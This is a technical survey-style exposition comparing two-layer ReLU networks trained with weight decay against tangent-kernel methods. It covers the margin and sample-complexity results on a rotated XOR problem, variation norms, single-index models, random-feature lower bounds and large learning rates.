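Each input has d coordinates. The pair (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. The label y is +1 if x₁ is non-zero and −1 if x₂ is non-zero. Each of the other d − 2 coordinates is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the label. In the plane of the first two coordinates, the data form a diamond with equal labels at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the classes. The label equals x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Both factors are always +1 or −1, so the task is to tell whether their signs agree.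 This is the XOR problem, a standard test case in learning theory, rotated by 45 degrees.

### Four neurons and their margin

Four neurons are enough to classify every input correctly:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|.

Classification depends only on the sign of the output. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies every output by 100 but changes no prediction, so a fair comparison of networks must correct for the size of the weights. The normalised margin does this by dividing the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training set by the squared weight norm, Σₖ (aₖ² + |wₖ|²). For the network above, y·f(x) is always 1 and the squared norm is 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, so the normalised margin is 1/8.

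No network of any width has a larger normalised margin over the whole distribution. For a single neuron with |a| = |w| = 1, the average of y times the neuron's output over the distribution is, up to sign, ¼ of the expected value of max(|w₁|, |s|) − max(|w₂|, |s|), where w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂, and s is the contribution of the noise coordinates to w·x. This is at most ¼. The average of y·f(x) for a whole network is therefore at most ¼ Σ|aₖ||wₖ|, which is at most ⅛ of the squared norm. The smallest value of y·f(x) cannot exceed its average, so the normalised margin is at most ⅛.

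The main theorem of Wei and colleagues compares two kinds of predictor trained on n examples from this distribution:

- The network predictor is a two-layer ReLU network without biases and with at least four neurons. It minimises the average logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), plus λ|θ|², where λ is at most some inverse power of n. Its error rate on new inputs is at most of order √(d/n).
- The kernel predictor is any function Σᵢ βᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K is the tangent kernel at infinite width. With probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ over a sample of up to d² examples, every choice of the coefficients βᵢ leaves an error rate above a constant that does not depend on d or n.

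Because the coefficients are arbitrary, the kernel result covers ridge regression with any penalty, early stopping and other loss functions. It also holds for any relative scale of the two layers' initial weights.

The theorem establishes how the data requirements grow with d. Raising d from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of examples that suffice for the network by ten, and the lower bound for the kernel by a hundred. The theorem does not establish error rates for a case such as d = 100 and n = 10,000. Ignoring constants, √(d/n) is 0.1 and n equals d², the largest sample that the kernel result allows, which suggests that the network misclassifies about a tenth of new inputs while the kernel's error stays at a fixed level. But the factors that come from the margin raise √(d/n) to about 5.7√(d/n), which is already above the 0.5 error rate of guessing, before a further unspecified constant.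 The kernel proof cannot give an error rate above ¼, and it requires n to be below an unspecified small constant times d².

### Why the kernel needs more data

Every input has length √(d − 1), so the tangent kernel of two inputs depends only on their inner product. The first two coordinates add −1, 0 or 1 to it. The d − 2 noise coordinates add a sum of random signs, typically about 10 in size when d = 100. The kernel's similarity score is therefore mostly noise, and the coefficients βᵢ can reweight training examples but not coordinates.

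The proof fixes the noise coordinates z and considers the four inputs that share them. If f classifies all four correctly, then f(1, 0, z) + f(−1, 0, z) is positive and f(0, 1, z) + f(0, −1, z) is negative. The nonzero signal coordinate shifts the input's inner product with each training example by at most 1, and flipping its sign reverses the shift. The shifts therefore cancel to first order in each sum, leaving a remainder of order |βᵢ|/d from each example. Both sums then lie within about S/d of 2g(z), where S = Σ|βᵢ| and g depends only on the noise. If |g(z)| is well above S/d, the two sums have the same sign, so the classifier gets at least one of the four inputs wrong.

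Wei and colleagues then show that |g(z)| is this large for a constant fraction of all z. Each training example adds to g a function that contains products zⱼzₖ of noise coordinates. There are about d²/2 of these products, so when n is a small fraction of d², the contributions of n random examples point in nearly independent directions and cannot cancel. The typical size of g is then at least of order √(Σβᵢ²), which is at least S/√n. This exceeds S/d when n is well below d². At d = 100 there are only 98 × 97 / 2 = 4,753 products, so the contributions of 10,000 examples can cancel and the argument no longer applies.

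Counting eigenvalues gives the same d². Consider XOR on inputs whose coordinates are all random signs, where the label is the product of two coordinates. A kernel that treats all directions alike must have the same eigenvalue for each of the d(d − 1)/2 products. The eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), so if K(x, x) = 1, each product's eigenvalue is at most 1/4,950 at d = 100. The squared kernel norm of the label function is one divided by its eigenvalue, so it is at least 4,950. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) uses the precise rate, an eigenvalue of order d⁻² for a product of two coordinates. In contrast, the variation norm of |x₁| − |x₂| is at most 4 for every d.

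The neurons in the tangent kernel point in random directions, and a random direction in 100 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.1 along any given coordinate. A kernel predictor that depends only on x₁ and x₂ would therefore need very large coefficients on the few neurons that point along those axes, which requires a very large kernel norm.

### From weak decay to a large margin

Weight decay favours large margins because it makes large outputs expensive. Any two-layer network is a network of unit norm, with normalised margin γ, scaled up to some squared norm R, and its outputs grow in proportion to R. On the training example with the smallest margin, y·f(x) equals Rγ and the logistic loss is about exp(−Rγ) when Rγ is large. Ignoring the other examples, the objective is roughly

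exp(−Rγ) + λR.

The best choice of R is (1/γ) log(γ/λ), which makes the objective equal to (λ/γ)(1 + log(γ/λ)). This value falls as the margin γ rises. With λ = 10⁻⁴, it is 0.0065 for γ = 1/8 and 0.0119 for γ = 1/16.

Wei and colleagues prove that the normalised margin of the minimiser converges to the largest possible value, γ*, as λ goes to zero. The result holds for ReLU networks of any depth and width, as long as some network of that shape separates the data. The proof compares the minimiser with the maximum-margin network scaled to the same norm. Both have the same penalty, so the minimiser cannot have the larger loss. Its average loss is at least 1/n of the loss on its worst example, and rearranging gives, approximately,

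γ ≥ γ* − (log n)/R.

R grows only logarithmically as λ shrinks. With the best R from above, the guaranteed margin reaches half the maximum only when λ falls to about γ*/n², or roughly 10⁻⁹ for n = 10,000 and γ* = 1/8. This is why the theorem requires λ to be an inverse power of n. For suitably small λ, a two-layer network still has at least a twentieth of the maximum margin even if training only brings its objective within a factor of two of the minimum.

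A large margin limits the error on new inputs because networks with small weights cannot fit random labels with a large margin. If the inputs have length at most C, a two-layer network of squared norm 1 can achieve an average agreement with n random labels of order at most C/√n. A training margin well above this level therefore reflects a real pattern. The error rate is bounded by a term of order C/(γ√(2n)), where γ is the maximum margin, plus smaller terms. In this problem C = √(d − 1) and γ is at least 1/8, which gives the √(d/n) in the theorem.

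The bound does not contain the width of the network. Adding neurons never lowers the maximum margin, since the extra neurons can have zero weights. The maximum stops rising at n + 1 neurons, where it equals half the largest margin of any function with variation norm 1.

When n is smaller than d, the bound is uninformative, and weight decay can favour the wrong function. For example, with d = 10,000 and n = 100, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the linear function w·x with w proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ separates them with a normalised margin of about 2. A function of the first two coordinates alone has a margin of at most 1/8 once all four corners appear in the sample, so the maximum-margin network must use the noise coordinates. The linear function is right on only half of new inputs, because it changes sign between x and −x while the label does not.

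The same gap between network and kernel appears in regression. As λ goes to zero, the minimiser of the regularised squared loss approaches the network of smallest norm that fits the data exactly. Wei and colleagues bound this network's test error, with the squared error capped at 1, by about √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor. The kernel lower bound also holds in regression.

### The same margin without weight decay

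Minimising the logistic loss without any penalty also tends to produce large margins. The loss never reaches zero, so once the network classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the gradient. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) analyses which function an infinitely wide network approaches, up to scale. If gradient flow trains both layers, the network approaches the function with the largest margin for a given variation norm. If gradient flow trains only the output layer and keeps the random hidden weights fixed, the network approaches the function with the largest margin for a given norm in the kernel space defined by the random ReLU features.

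The difference comes from how neurons grow. When both layers train, the gradient for a neuron's output weight is proportional to the size of its hidden weights, and vice versa. A neuron with balanced layers therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current size, and neurons that point in useful directions outgrow the others exponentially. This concentrates the learned function on a few directions, as a penalty on absolute values does. When only the output layer trains, a neuron's growth rate does not depend on its output weight, and the learned function stays spread over many neurons.

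The theorem for training both layers requires several assumptions:

- The output of a neuron scales with the square of its weights, and for every neuron there is another with the opposite output.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- The network can fit arbitrary labels on the training inputs.
- The initial neurons cover every direction, as they do when the weights are normally distributed.
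- The neuron's output is differentiable in its weights, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly. This excludes ReLU but allows the squared ReLU.
- The relative weights of the training examples in the gradient converge, and so does the normalised distribution of neurons.

Chizat and Bach leave open whether the convergence in the last assumption always occurs. They prove a version of it for ReLU networks, but only for a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, and under an extra condition that they say is arguably too strong.

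The theorem also gives no rate in training time or in the number of neurons. Chizat and Bach obtain rates for simpler procedures that use the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss. Training only the output layer brings the margin within order 1/√t of its maximum after t steps. If training changes the size of each neuron but not its direction, the gap to the best variation-norm margin available with those directions is of order (log t)/√t. The second procedure is of limited use in high dimensions, where approximating a function of small variation norm with fixed random directions can take exponentially many neurons.

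Chizat and Bach also bound the test error of the variation-norm classifier when some projection of the inputs onto r dimensions keeps the classes apart. The bound has the form (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)/√n, up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, where R is now the largest input length and Δ is the distance between the classes after projection. For the kernel classifier, they prove the same bound only with r equal to the full dimension d. In the example of Wei and colleagues, r = 2, Δ = √2 and R = √(d − 1), so the variation-norm bound requires about d^2.5 examples. Wei and colleagues need only order d, but the Chizat and Bach bound applies to a much wider class of problems.

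Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using networks with 1,000 hidden units. The first two coordinates placed each input in one of nine small discs with randomly assigned labels, and the other coordinates were noise. Training both layers gave a lower test error across sample sizes in dimension d = 15 and across dimensions with n = 256 samples.

### Reaching the optimum

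The theorem of Wei and colleagues concerns the global minimum of the penalised loss, which training may miss. To address this, they also prove that a form of noisy gradient descent reaches the minimum in polynomial time when the network is infinitely wide.

In that limit the network is a distribution over neurons, and the objective is convex in the distribution even though it is not convex in the weights of any finite network. The noisy algorithm follows gradient flow and continually replaces a tiny fraction σ of the neurons with fresh random ones. When the current distribution is far from optimal, either the existing neurons are moving fast enough to reduce the objective, or adding a neuron in some direction would reduce it. In the second case, the random replacements put a small mass of neurons in that direction, and this mass grows exponentially because each neuron grows at a rate proportional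 to its size. The time to come within ε of the minimum is of order d²/ε⁴, times a polynomial in the number of examples and other problem constants.

The exponential growth allows the noise to be very small, and the theorem sets σ exponentially small in d. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, even the most favourable reading of the formula gives σ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A finite network would need about 10¹⁰⁰ neurons for the noise to replace one per unit of time. The result therefore shows that time is not an obstacle at infinite width, but not that a network of practical size reaches the optimum. The continuous-time theorem also assumes that the dynamics have a solution and that the neuron's output is differentiable, and the second assumption again excludes ReLU. A version with discrete steps removes the first assumption but requires a smoother activation.

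Later work reduced the width, mostly by analysing training directly instead of the minimiser. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) lists the width required for XOR as infinite in the result of Wei and colleagues and of order dᵈ in a 2022 result by Telgarsky. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that SGD on the logistic loss learns XOR with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, using a ReLU network of polynomial width. It describes both methods in Wei and colleagues, finding the global optimum and training an infinitely wide network, as computationally intractable. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), the number of neurons and the number of steps in the SGD result need only be polylogarithmic in d, and a constant number of neurons is enough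 with a quadratic activation.

These results answer the practical form of the objection, since a finite network can learn the task with far less data than the kernel needs. They do not prove that training with weight decay finds the minimiser of the penalised loss. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) summarises a 2020 result by Daniely and Malach that includes the penalty. Gradient descent with an L2 penalty trains a two-layer network of polynomial width to a small error on parities, which generalise XOR to more coordinates, while kernel methods of polynomial dimension and norm fail. However, the input distribution partly reveals which coordinates matter, gradient descent uses the whole distribution instead of a sample, and the proof does not make the error arbitrarily small.

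*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reports that, for noisy training in general, researchers have since proved convergence at finite width when every update includes Gaussian noise. This constant noise adds an entropy term that favours spread-out neurons to the objective, so the optimum is not exactly the one that weight decay defines. The same paper describes convergence under milder assumptions as largely open. A major obstacle is controlling how far a finite network drifts from its infinite-width limit.

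### Margins in trained networks

The experiments of Wei and colleagues used small teacher networks and handwritten digits rather than the distribution in their theorem. In the comparison with the kernel that corresponds to training only the output layer, a teacher with six hidden units labelled inputs in 20 dimensions, and the student had as many hidden units as training examples. Averaged over 100 trials, the network had clearly lower test error than the kernel as the sample grew, in both classification and regression. The penalty was λ = 10⁻⁸, which over 20,000 steps shrinks a weight by less than 0.1% even at a learning rate of 1. The experiment therefore shows an advantage of training both layers but gives little evidence about weight decay.

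Other experiments varied the network's width from 16 to 1,024 hidden units on data from a teacher with ten hidden units, and from 64 to 32,768 on MNIST digits. As the width grew, the test error fell and the normalised margin rose, which matches the prediction that extra neurons cannot lower the maximum margin. The MNIST results come from a single run per width. On the synthetic data, with a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 10⁻⁵ and 80,000 steps, decay by itself would shrink a weight by about 15%, so much of the rise in margin may come from the logistic loss rather than the penalty.

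A separate experiment with one-dimensional inputs supports the link between weak decay and maximum margin more directly. Wei and colleagues penalised the biases as well as the weights and compared the trained network with a nearly exact maximum-margin solution computed from 1,000 fixed features. As λ fell, the network's margin approached the maximum, and at λ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴ the two functions looked almost the same.

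The clearest test of weight decay compared λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ with λ = 0 from the same large starting weights, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The 200 training examples, in 20 dimensions, came from the ten-unit teacher, and each run lasted 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Both networks fitted the training data within 50 steps, but over 20 trials the network with decay ended with a larger margin and higher test accuracy. To test whether the networks had left the kernel regime, Wei and colleagues counted how often a neuron switched on or off for a training example. Few neurons did so without decay, and many more did with it. Decay alone would have cut a weight to about 14% of its starting value over the run, so the network could not have stayed near its initial weights.

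Chizat and Bach observed a network leave the kernel regime without any penalty. They trained a ReLU network on two-dimensional inputs, starting with very large weights (standard deviation 40) and a small step size. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel and later moved to the one for the variation norm. Wei and colleagues may have stopped training their networks without weight decay during the first phase.

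## Learning a function of one hidden direction

In the classification example the labels depended on two of the coordinates. Suppose now that they depend on a single direction, which need not line up with any coordinate, and that the task is regression. The target is

f(x) = ReLU(u·x),

where u is an unknown vector of length one in d dimensions. This function is itself a network with one neuron, so the whole difficulty lies in finding where that neuron points.

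The variation norm of the target is 1 in every dimension. One neuron with a = 1 and w = u represents the target, with Σ|aₖ||wₖ| = 1. No network can represent it with a smaller sum. The output of neuron k changes at a rate of at most |aₖ||wₖ| as x moves, so the slope of a network is at most Σ|aₖ||wₖ|, and the target has slope 1 wherever u·x is positive.

The kernel norm of the same function is infinite. Training only the output weights, over random hidden directions and with inputs on a sphere, gives a kernel whose eigenfunctions are polynomials in the coordinates of x. The Nₖ independent eigenfunctions of degree k share one eigenvalue, as the products of two coordinates did in the XOR example. The kernel's value at two inputs is the average, over all directions, of the product of a neuron's outputs at those inputs, so this eigenvalue is Sₖ/Nₖ, where Sₖ is the sum of one neuron's squared coefficients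 at degree k. The squared kernel norm is the sum of the function's squared coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue, so each degree present in the neuron contributes Nₖ. A ReLU neuron has components of degree 0, degree 1 and every even degree. In 100 dimensions its squared kernel norm is therefore 1 + 100 + 5,049 + 4,416,225 + ⋯, a sum that grows without limit.

The full tangent kernel also includes the effect of training the hidden weights, which raises the eigenvalue at degree k by a factor of order k². Since Nₖ grows as k^(d−2), the sum still diverges in three or more dimensions. It converges in two dimensions, the case of a single input with a bias, which is why a corner had a finite penalty under the tangent kernel on the line.

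A kernel method can approximate the neuron even though the neuron's norm is infinite, but the norm of the approximation, and with it the amount of data needed, grows without bound as the approximation improves.

### Why the dimension drops out of the norm

Bach (2014) showed in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that the variation norm adapts in this way to any function that depends on a few directions. Let f(x) = g(u·x), where u is a unit vector and g is a function of one variable. Any network Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖz + bₖ) for g becomes a network for f if we replace each number wₖ by the vector wₖu, which has the same length. The variation norm of f is therefore at most that of g. It is also at least that of g, because restricting a network for f to the line x = zu gives a network for g whose hidden weights are no longer. The same construction works for functions of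 a few directions, and the variation norm doesn't depend on the ambient dimension d.

The construction fails for the kernel norm because it puts all the weight on neurons that point along u or −u, a vanishing fraction of all directions. The squared penalty that defines the kernel norm is infinite for such a concentration, as it was for a kink on the line.

As in the classification example, a small norm limits how well a network can fit noise. For functions with variation norm at most V and inputs of length at most R, Bach's bound on the gap between training and test loss is of order VR/√n. For this target, with inputs of length √d, the bound is of order √(d/n).

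When g can be any function of bounded slope rather than a single neuron, the network needs a norm that grows with n to approximate it, and the rate is slower. Bach bounds the excess test loss by √d·n^(−1/4) for one hidden direction and √d·n^(−1/(s+3)) for s of them, up to logarithms. Without this structure, the exponent is −1/(d+3). Halving these bounds takes 16 times as much data with one hidden direction, and about 10³¹ times as much with no structure in 100 dimensions. For the kernel space, Bach obtains only the unstructured rate, except when the target is linear. This is an upper bound on the kernel's error, so it does not by itself prove that kernels do badly.

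### What a rotation-invariant kernel can learn

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved the missing lower bound in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and their kernels depend only on the inner product of the two inputs. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth has this form when the starting weights are independent Gaussians. With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) samples, every method that uses such a kernel has a test error at least as large as the part of the target that no polynomial of degree ℓ can capture. With more than about d^ℓ samples, kernel ridge regression attains this error if the kernel has large enough eigenvalues up to degree ℓ and the ridge penalty is small. Between these two sample sizes, kernel ridge regression in effect fits a polynomial of degree ℓ, and extra data barely reduce the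 error.

A kernel predictor is a combination of n functions K(x, xᵢ), one per training input. The degree-k parts of these functions span at most n dimensions of a space with Nₖ dimensions. Since neither the kernel nor the inputs favour any direction, this span captures on average at most a share n/Nₖ of the target's degree-k part. In 100 dimensions, Nₖ is about 5,050, 171,700 and 4.4 million for k = 2, 3 and 4. With 10,000 samples, a kernel therefore captures on average at most about 0.2% of the degree-4 part of any target, even if that part depends on a single direction.

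For the ReLU neuron, the formulas of Ghorbani and colleagues give the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained at each stage. This share follows from the squares of the neuron's Hermite coefficients (its components on polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution).

| Samples at d = 100 | Degree learned | Coefficients of that degree | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
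| 10² to 10⁴ | 1 | 100 | 27% |
| 10⁴ to 10⁶ | 2 | 5,050 | 3.3% |
| 10⁶ to 10⁸ | 3 | 171,700 | 3.3% |
| 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ | 4 | 4.4 million | 1.4% |

The third row repeats the second because a ReLU neuron has no component of degree 3. The theorem gives only powers of d, so at d = 100 each improvement may come earlier than the table suggests, closer to the number of coefficients.

The kernel's loss on this target is small in absolute terms because a quadratic polynomial explains almost 97% of the variance. Reducing the remaining error takes many more samples, since at high degrees ℓ it falls roughly as ℓ^(−3/2). An eightfold reduction therefore needs four times the degree, and the degree is the exponent in the sample size. By contrast, gradient descent on a single neuron reaches an error of order (d log d)/n under some technical conditions on the activation, according to an earlier theorem that Ghorbani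 and colleagues cite. Ignoring constants, this gives an error of about 0.0005 with a million samples, compared with 0.011 for the kernel.

Other functions of one direction are much harder for the kernel to learn. The cubic z³ − 3z, with z = u·x, has no component of degree 0, 1 or 2. A rotation-invariant kernel predicts it no better than a constant does unless it has close to d³ samples, or about a million in 100 dimensions.

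Ghorbani and colleagues also checked that the placement of the neurons accounts for the gap. Their target was the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates, in 30 and 50 dimensions. A network linearised in its hidden weights did no better than a constant prediction. When they used their knowledge of the target to place the neurons along the coordinate axes, and fitted only the output weights, the test error fell well below that of a constant prediction.

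### How many random features one neuron needs

A network whose hidden weights stay near their random starting values is limited by its width as well as by the amount of data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that with unlimited data and between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, a network with a frozen hidden layer fits only a polynomial of degree ℓ. A network linearised in its hidden weights fits degree ℓ + 1, since it has d parameters per neuron.

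Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a more drastic bound. Suppose one draws r features from any distribution that does not depend on the target, and combines them with coefficients cᵢ to approximate a neuron ReLU(w·x + b) on Gaussian inputs. A squared error of at most 1/50 then requires

r · max|cᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d)/(200d⁴)

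for some constant c > 0, so either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in the dimension. The features may be deep networks with random weights, or the kernel functions K(x, xᵢ) of a training sample.

The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction to make a wave, a function that oscillates rapidly along that direction. On average over directions, the wave has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function, including each feature. If the features could approximate each neuron using few terms and small coefficients, they could also approximate the wave, but the tiny correlations rule that out.

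The neuron in this theorem is much steeper than ReLU(u·x). Its weight vector has length d³, a million in 100 dimensions, and its bias can be as large as about 6d⁴. Yehudai and Shamir note that one can trade steepness against accuracy. For a weight vector of length one, their argument applies only when the required error is below roughly 1/(50d³), about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in 100 dimensions. This is consistent with the table above, where a few thousand coefficients already explain most of the unit neuron. The resources needed grow exponentially with d when the target is steep or the required accuracy is extreme, and otherwise polynomially with a growing exponent. The weight decay penalty also increases with steepness, since the variation norm of the steep neuron is d³, but it grows in proportion to the slope and not exponentially in d.

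### Which functions the norm makes expensive

The variation norm favours functions that depend on few directions, but it does not favour every function that looks simple. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) derives the norm's value for general functions of several inputs, which shows what else it penalises. The paper leaves the biases and an added linear term unpenalised.

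Their formula uses the Radon transform, the operation behind computed tomography. For a unit vector w and an offset b, the transform Rf(w, b) is the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = b. For smooth, integrable functions in odd dimensions, the norm is

‖f‖ = γ ∫∫ |∂ᵇ Rf(w, b)| dw db, with ∂ᵇ the (d+1)-th derivative in b and γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

The formula integrates f over every hyperplane, differentiates the result d + 1 times with respect to the hyperplane's position along its normal, and adds up the absolute values over all hyperplanes. With one input, the hyperplanes are points and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|, the total absolute change in slope. A definition by duality extends it to even dimensions and to functions with kinks. For a finite network whose neurons have distinct boundaries, this definition gives Σ|aₖ||wₖ|.

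The formula comes from working out which neurons f must contain. A neuron's second derivatives are zero except on its boundary, so the Laplacian of f at a point (the sum of f's second derivatives along the coordinates) is the total output weight of the neurons whose boundaries pass through that point. Inverting the Radon transform recovers the weight on each hyperplane, up to a linear function, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of these weights.

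The number of derivatives required for a finite norm grows with the dimension, so smoothness that suffices in a few dimensions fails in many. The bump (1 − |x|²)², set to zero outside the unit ball, has a finite norm in three dimensions and an infinite one in five. For odd d ≥ 3, the bump (1 − |x|²)ᵏ has a finite norm only if k is at least (d + 1)/2. Even with k slightly above this threshold, the norm is of order d². In 101 dimensions it is at least 10,706, compared with 1 for a single neuron. Shrinking a bump to a tenth of its width multiplies its norm by ten.

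In two or more dimensions, the pyramid max(0, 1 − Σ|xᵢ|) has an infinite norm, although a network with two hidden layers represents it exactly with finite weights. Ongie and colleagues prove that a typical piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has an infinite norm. They conjecture that a continuous piecewise linear function has a finite norm only when a two-layer network of finite width represents it exactly.

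An infinite norm means that networks with bounded weights cannot come arbitrarily close to the function everywhere. A network trained with weight decay can still fit any finite sample from the pyramid, but with a different function, and its weights must grow as the sample becomes dense. The neurons of a two-layer network extend along whole hyperplanes, so confining a function to a small region requires many of them to cancel outside it.

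No kernel can reproduce these preferences, because every kernel norm obeys the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖², and the norm here violates it. For two neurons of norm 1 that point in different and not opposite directions, the sum and the difference both have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

### Finding the direction by training

The results so far for the network concern the function of smallest norm, which training may not find. Bach considers an algorithm that adds one neuron at a time. At each step it searches for the unit vector v that maximises |Σᵢ rᵢ ReLU(v·xᵢ)|, where rᵢ is the current error on example i. This search is NP-hard in general, even to within a constant factor of the best solution, and Bach knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that keeps his statistical guarantees.

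Worst-case hardness does not rule out success on well-behaved data, and most recent theory assumes Gaussian inputs. The literature calls g(u·x) a single-index model and a function of several hidden directions a multi-index model. For Gaussian inputs, how hard it is to find u depends on g. Early in training, a neuron is nearly orthogonal to u, and their overlap ρ is about 1/√d. The gradient carries information about u only through this overlap, and the amount depends on the information exponent k, the lowest positive degree at which g has a Hermite component. A lemma in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) bounds the gradient signal by a multiple of ρ^(k−1).

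For ReLU(u·x) the exponent is 1, because the function has a linear component. The factor is then 1, and the gradient pushes the neuron towards u from the start. The cubic z³ − 3z has exponent 3, so with ρ = 0.1 in 100 dimensions the signal is about a hundredth as strong, and the noise from a small sample can easily hide it. The objection that gradient descent may not find the direction is therefore weak for this section's target and stronger for others.

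Transforming the labels removes much of the difficulty. The square of the cubic has a degree-2 component, so squared labels reveal the direction at a lower degree than the original labels do. The generative exponent is the lowest degree achievable by transforming the labels. It never exceeds the information exponent and is at most two for almost all common models. A training algorithm can transform the labels implicitly, through its choice of loss or by reusing examples across steps.

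*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves that a gradient-based algorithm can train a two-layer network to recover u from about max(d^(s/2), d) samples in polynomial time, where s is the generative exponent. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through noisy averages. The algorithm needs on the order of d samples when s is 1 or 2, and d² when s is 4. It adds a perturbation of the weights to its gradient steps, so the theorem does not cover ordinary gradient descent.

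When the function depends on several hidden directions, the neurons must find all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can learn a polynomial of a fixed number of hidden directions from d^(1+o(1)) samples, close to the minimum of order d that any method needs. A 2022 guarantee required about d² samples. They train the network one layer at a time, starting with the hidden weights.

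Early in training, each neuron evolves almost independently, and a training step acts like multiplication by a matrix built from the data. This matrix has large eigenvalues along the hidden directions and smaller ones from sampling noise. Suppose that each step leaves the strongest hidden direction unchanged, multiplies a weaker one by 0.8 and multiplies the noise by 0.4. After two steps, 16% of the noise remains in each of nearly d directions. After ten steps, only 0.01% of the noise remains, while the weaker hidden direction keeps 11% of its initial relative size. After fifty steps, that direction has fallen to about 0.001%, and all the neurons point the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the hidden layer after the noise has gone but before the weaker directions have.

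The theorem assumes that the second-order information in the transformed labels covers every hidden direction, which excludes some targets that a network could learn only in stages. The activation must be smooth and behave like a quadratic near zero, which rules out ReLU. Zhang and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which ordinary gradient descent finds some of the hidden directions with order d samples, but without a guarantee of finding all of them.

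Unlike Bach's result, these theorems establish that training can reach the hidden directions. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the stopping time and a moderately large learning rate. Small weights are not the reason the network keeps the right directions. Weight decay alone cannot turn a neuron towards u, because it shrinks a weight vector without changing its direction.

Weight decay can still help indirectly. A hidden weight vector has a part along u, which the gradient of the data loss sustains, and a random remainder from initialisation. If this gradient does not act on the remainder, decay with ηλ = 10⁻⁴ per step shrinks it tenfold in about 23,000 steps, which turns the neuron towards u. In a real network the remainder also affects the output, so the gradient does act on it, and this calculation is only a guide. Daniely and Malach's parity result, mentioned in the previous section,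 includes an L2 penalty, but for the models here the evidence that training finds the directions is much stronger than the evidence that weight decay is responsible.

### Data without a hidden direction

Real data may not depend on only a few directions. Wrongly assuming that they do appears to do little statistical harm, because Bach's bounds for the variation norm and for the kernel have the same exponent, −1/(d+3), when no structure is assumed. However, the kernel is much easier to compute, and it needs only about d samples for a linear target or d² for a quadratic one, so there may be little reason to prefer the network.

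The comparison also depends on the inputs. Uniform inputs on a sphere are hard for a kernel because they vary equally in every direction, whereas images and most other natural data vary far more in some directions than in others. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the inputs lie close to a subspace, the performance of random-feature methods may depend on its dimension and not on d. A polynomial of degree exactly 4 has 715 coefficients in ten variables and 4.4 million in a hundred. So if the subspace has low dimension and contains the hidden direction, a kernel could learn the function from a modest sample. If the labels depend on a direction in which the inputs hardly vary, the problem is at least as hard for the kernel as before, and the inputs also give a network little information about that direction.

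## Large learning rates in place of weight decay

The training guarantee of Zhang and colleagues relied partly on a moderately large learning rate. A large learning rate also acts as a regulariser, because gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves sharply. Many researchers associate flat minima with good generalisation, so large steps might be able to replace weight decay. Regression with noisy labels is a demanding test of this idea, because a network that fits every label exactly also fits the noise.

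This section uses the average loss L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² instead of the sum used so far, which divides every curvature by n. The network has an output bias except where stated.

### Where gradient descent can settle

Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is roughly ½hz², where z is the displacement from the minimum and h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies z by 1 − ηh, which shrinks it only if ηh is below 2. With η = 0.5, the curvature must therefore be below 4. A curvature of 3 multiplies z by −0.5 at every step, while a curvature of 5 multiplies it by −1.5 and makes the weights overshoot further each time.

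With many weights, the same holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

In practice, the sharpness of a network trained with full-batch gradient descent tends to rise until it reaches this limit of 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026, *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*). Above the limit, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, and higher-order terms of the loss turn the oscillation into a drift towards lower sharpness.

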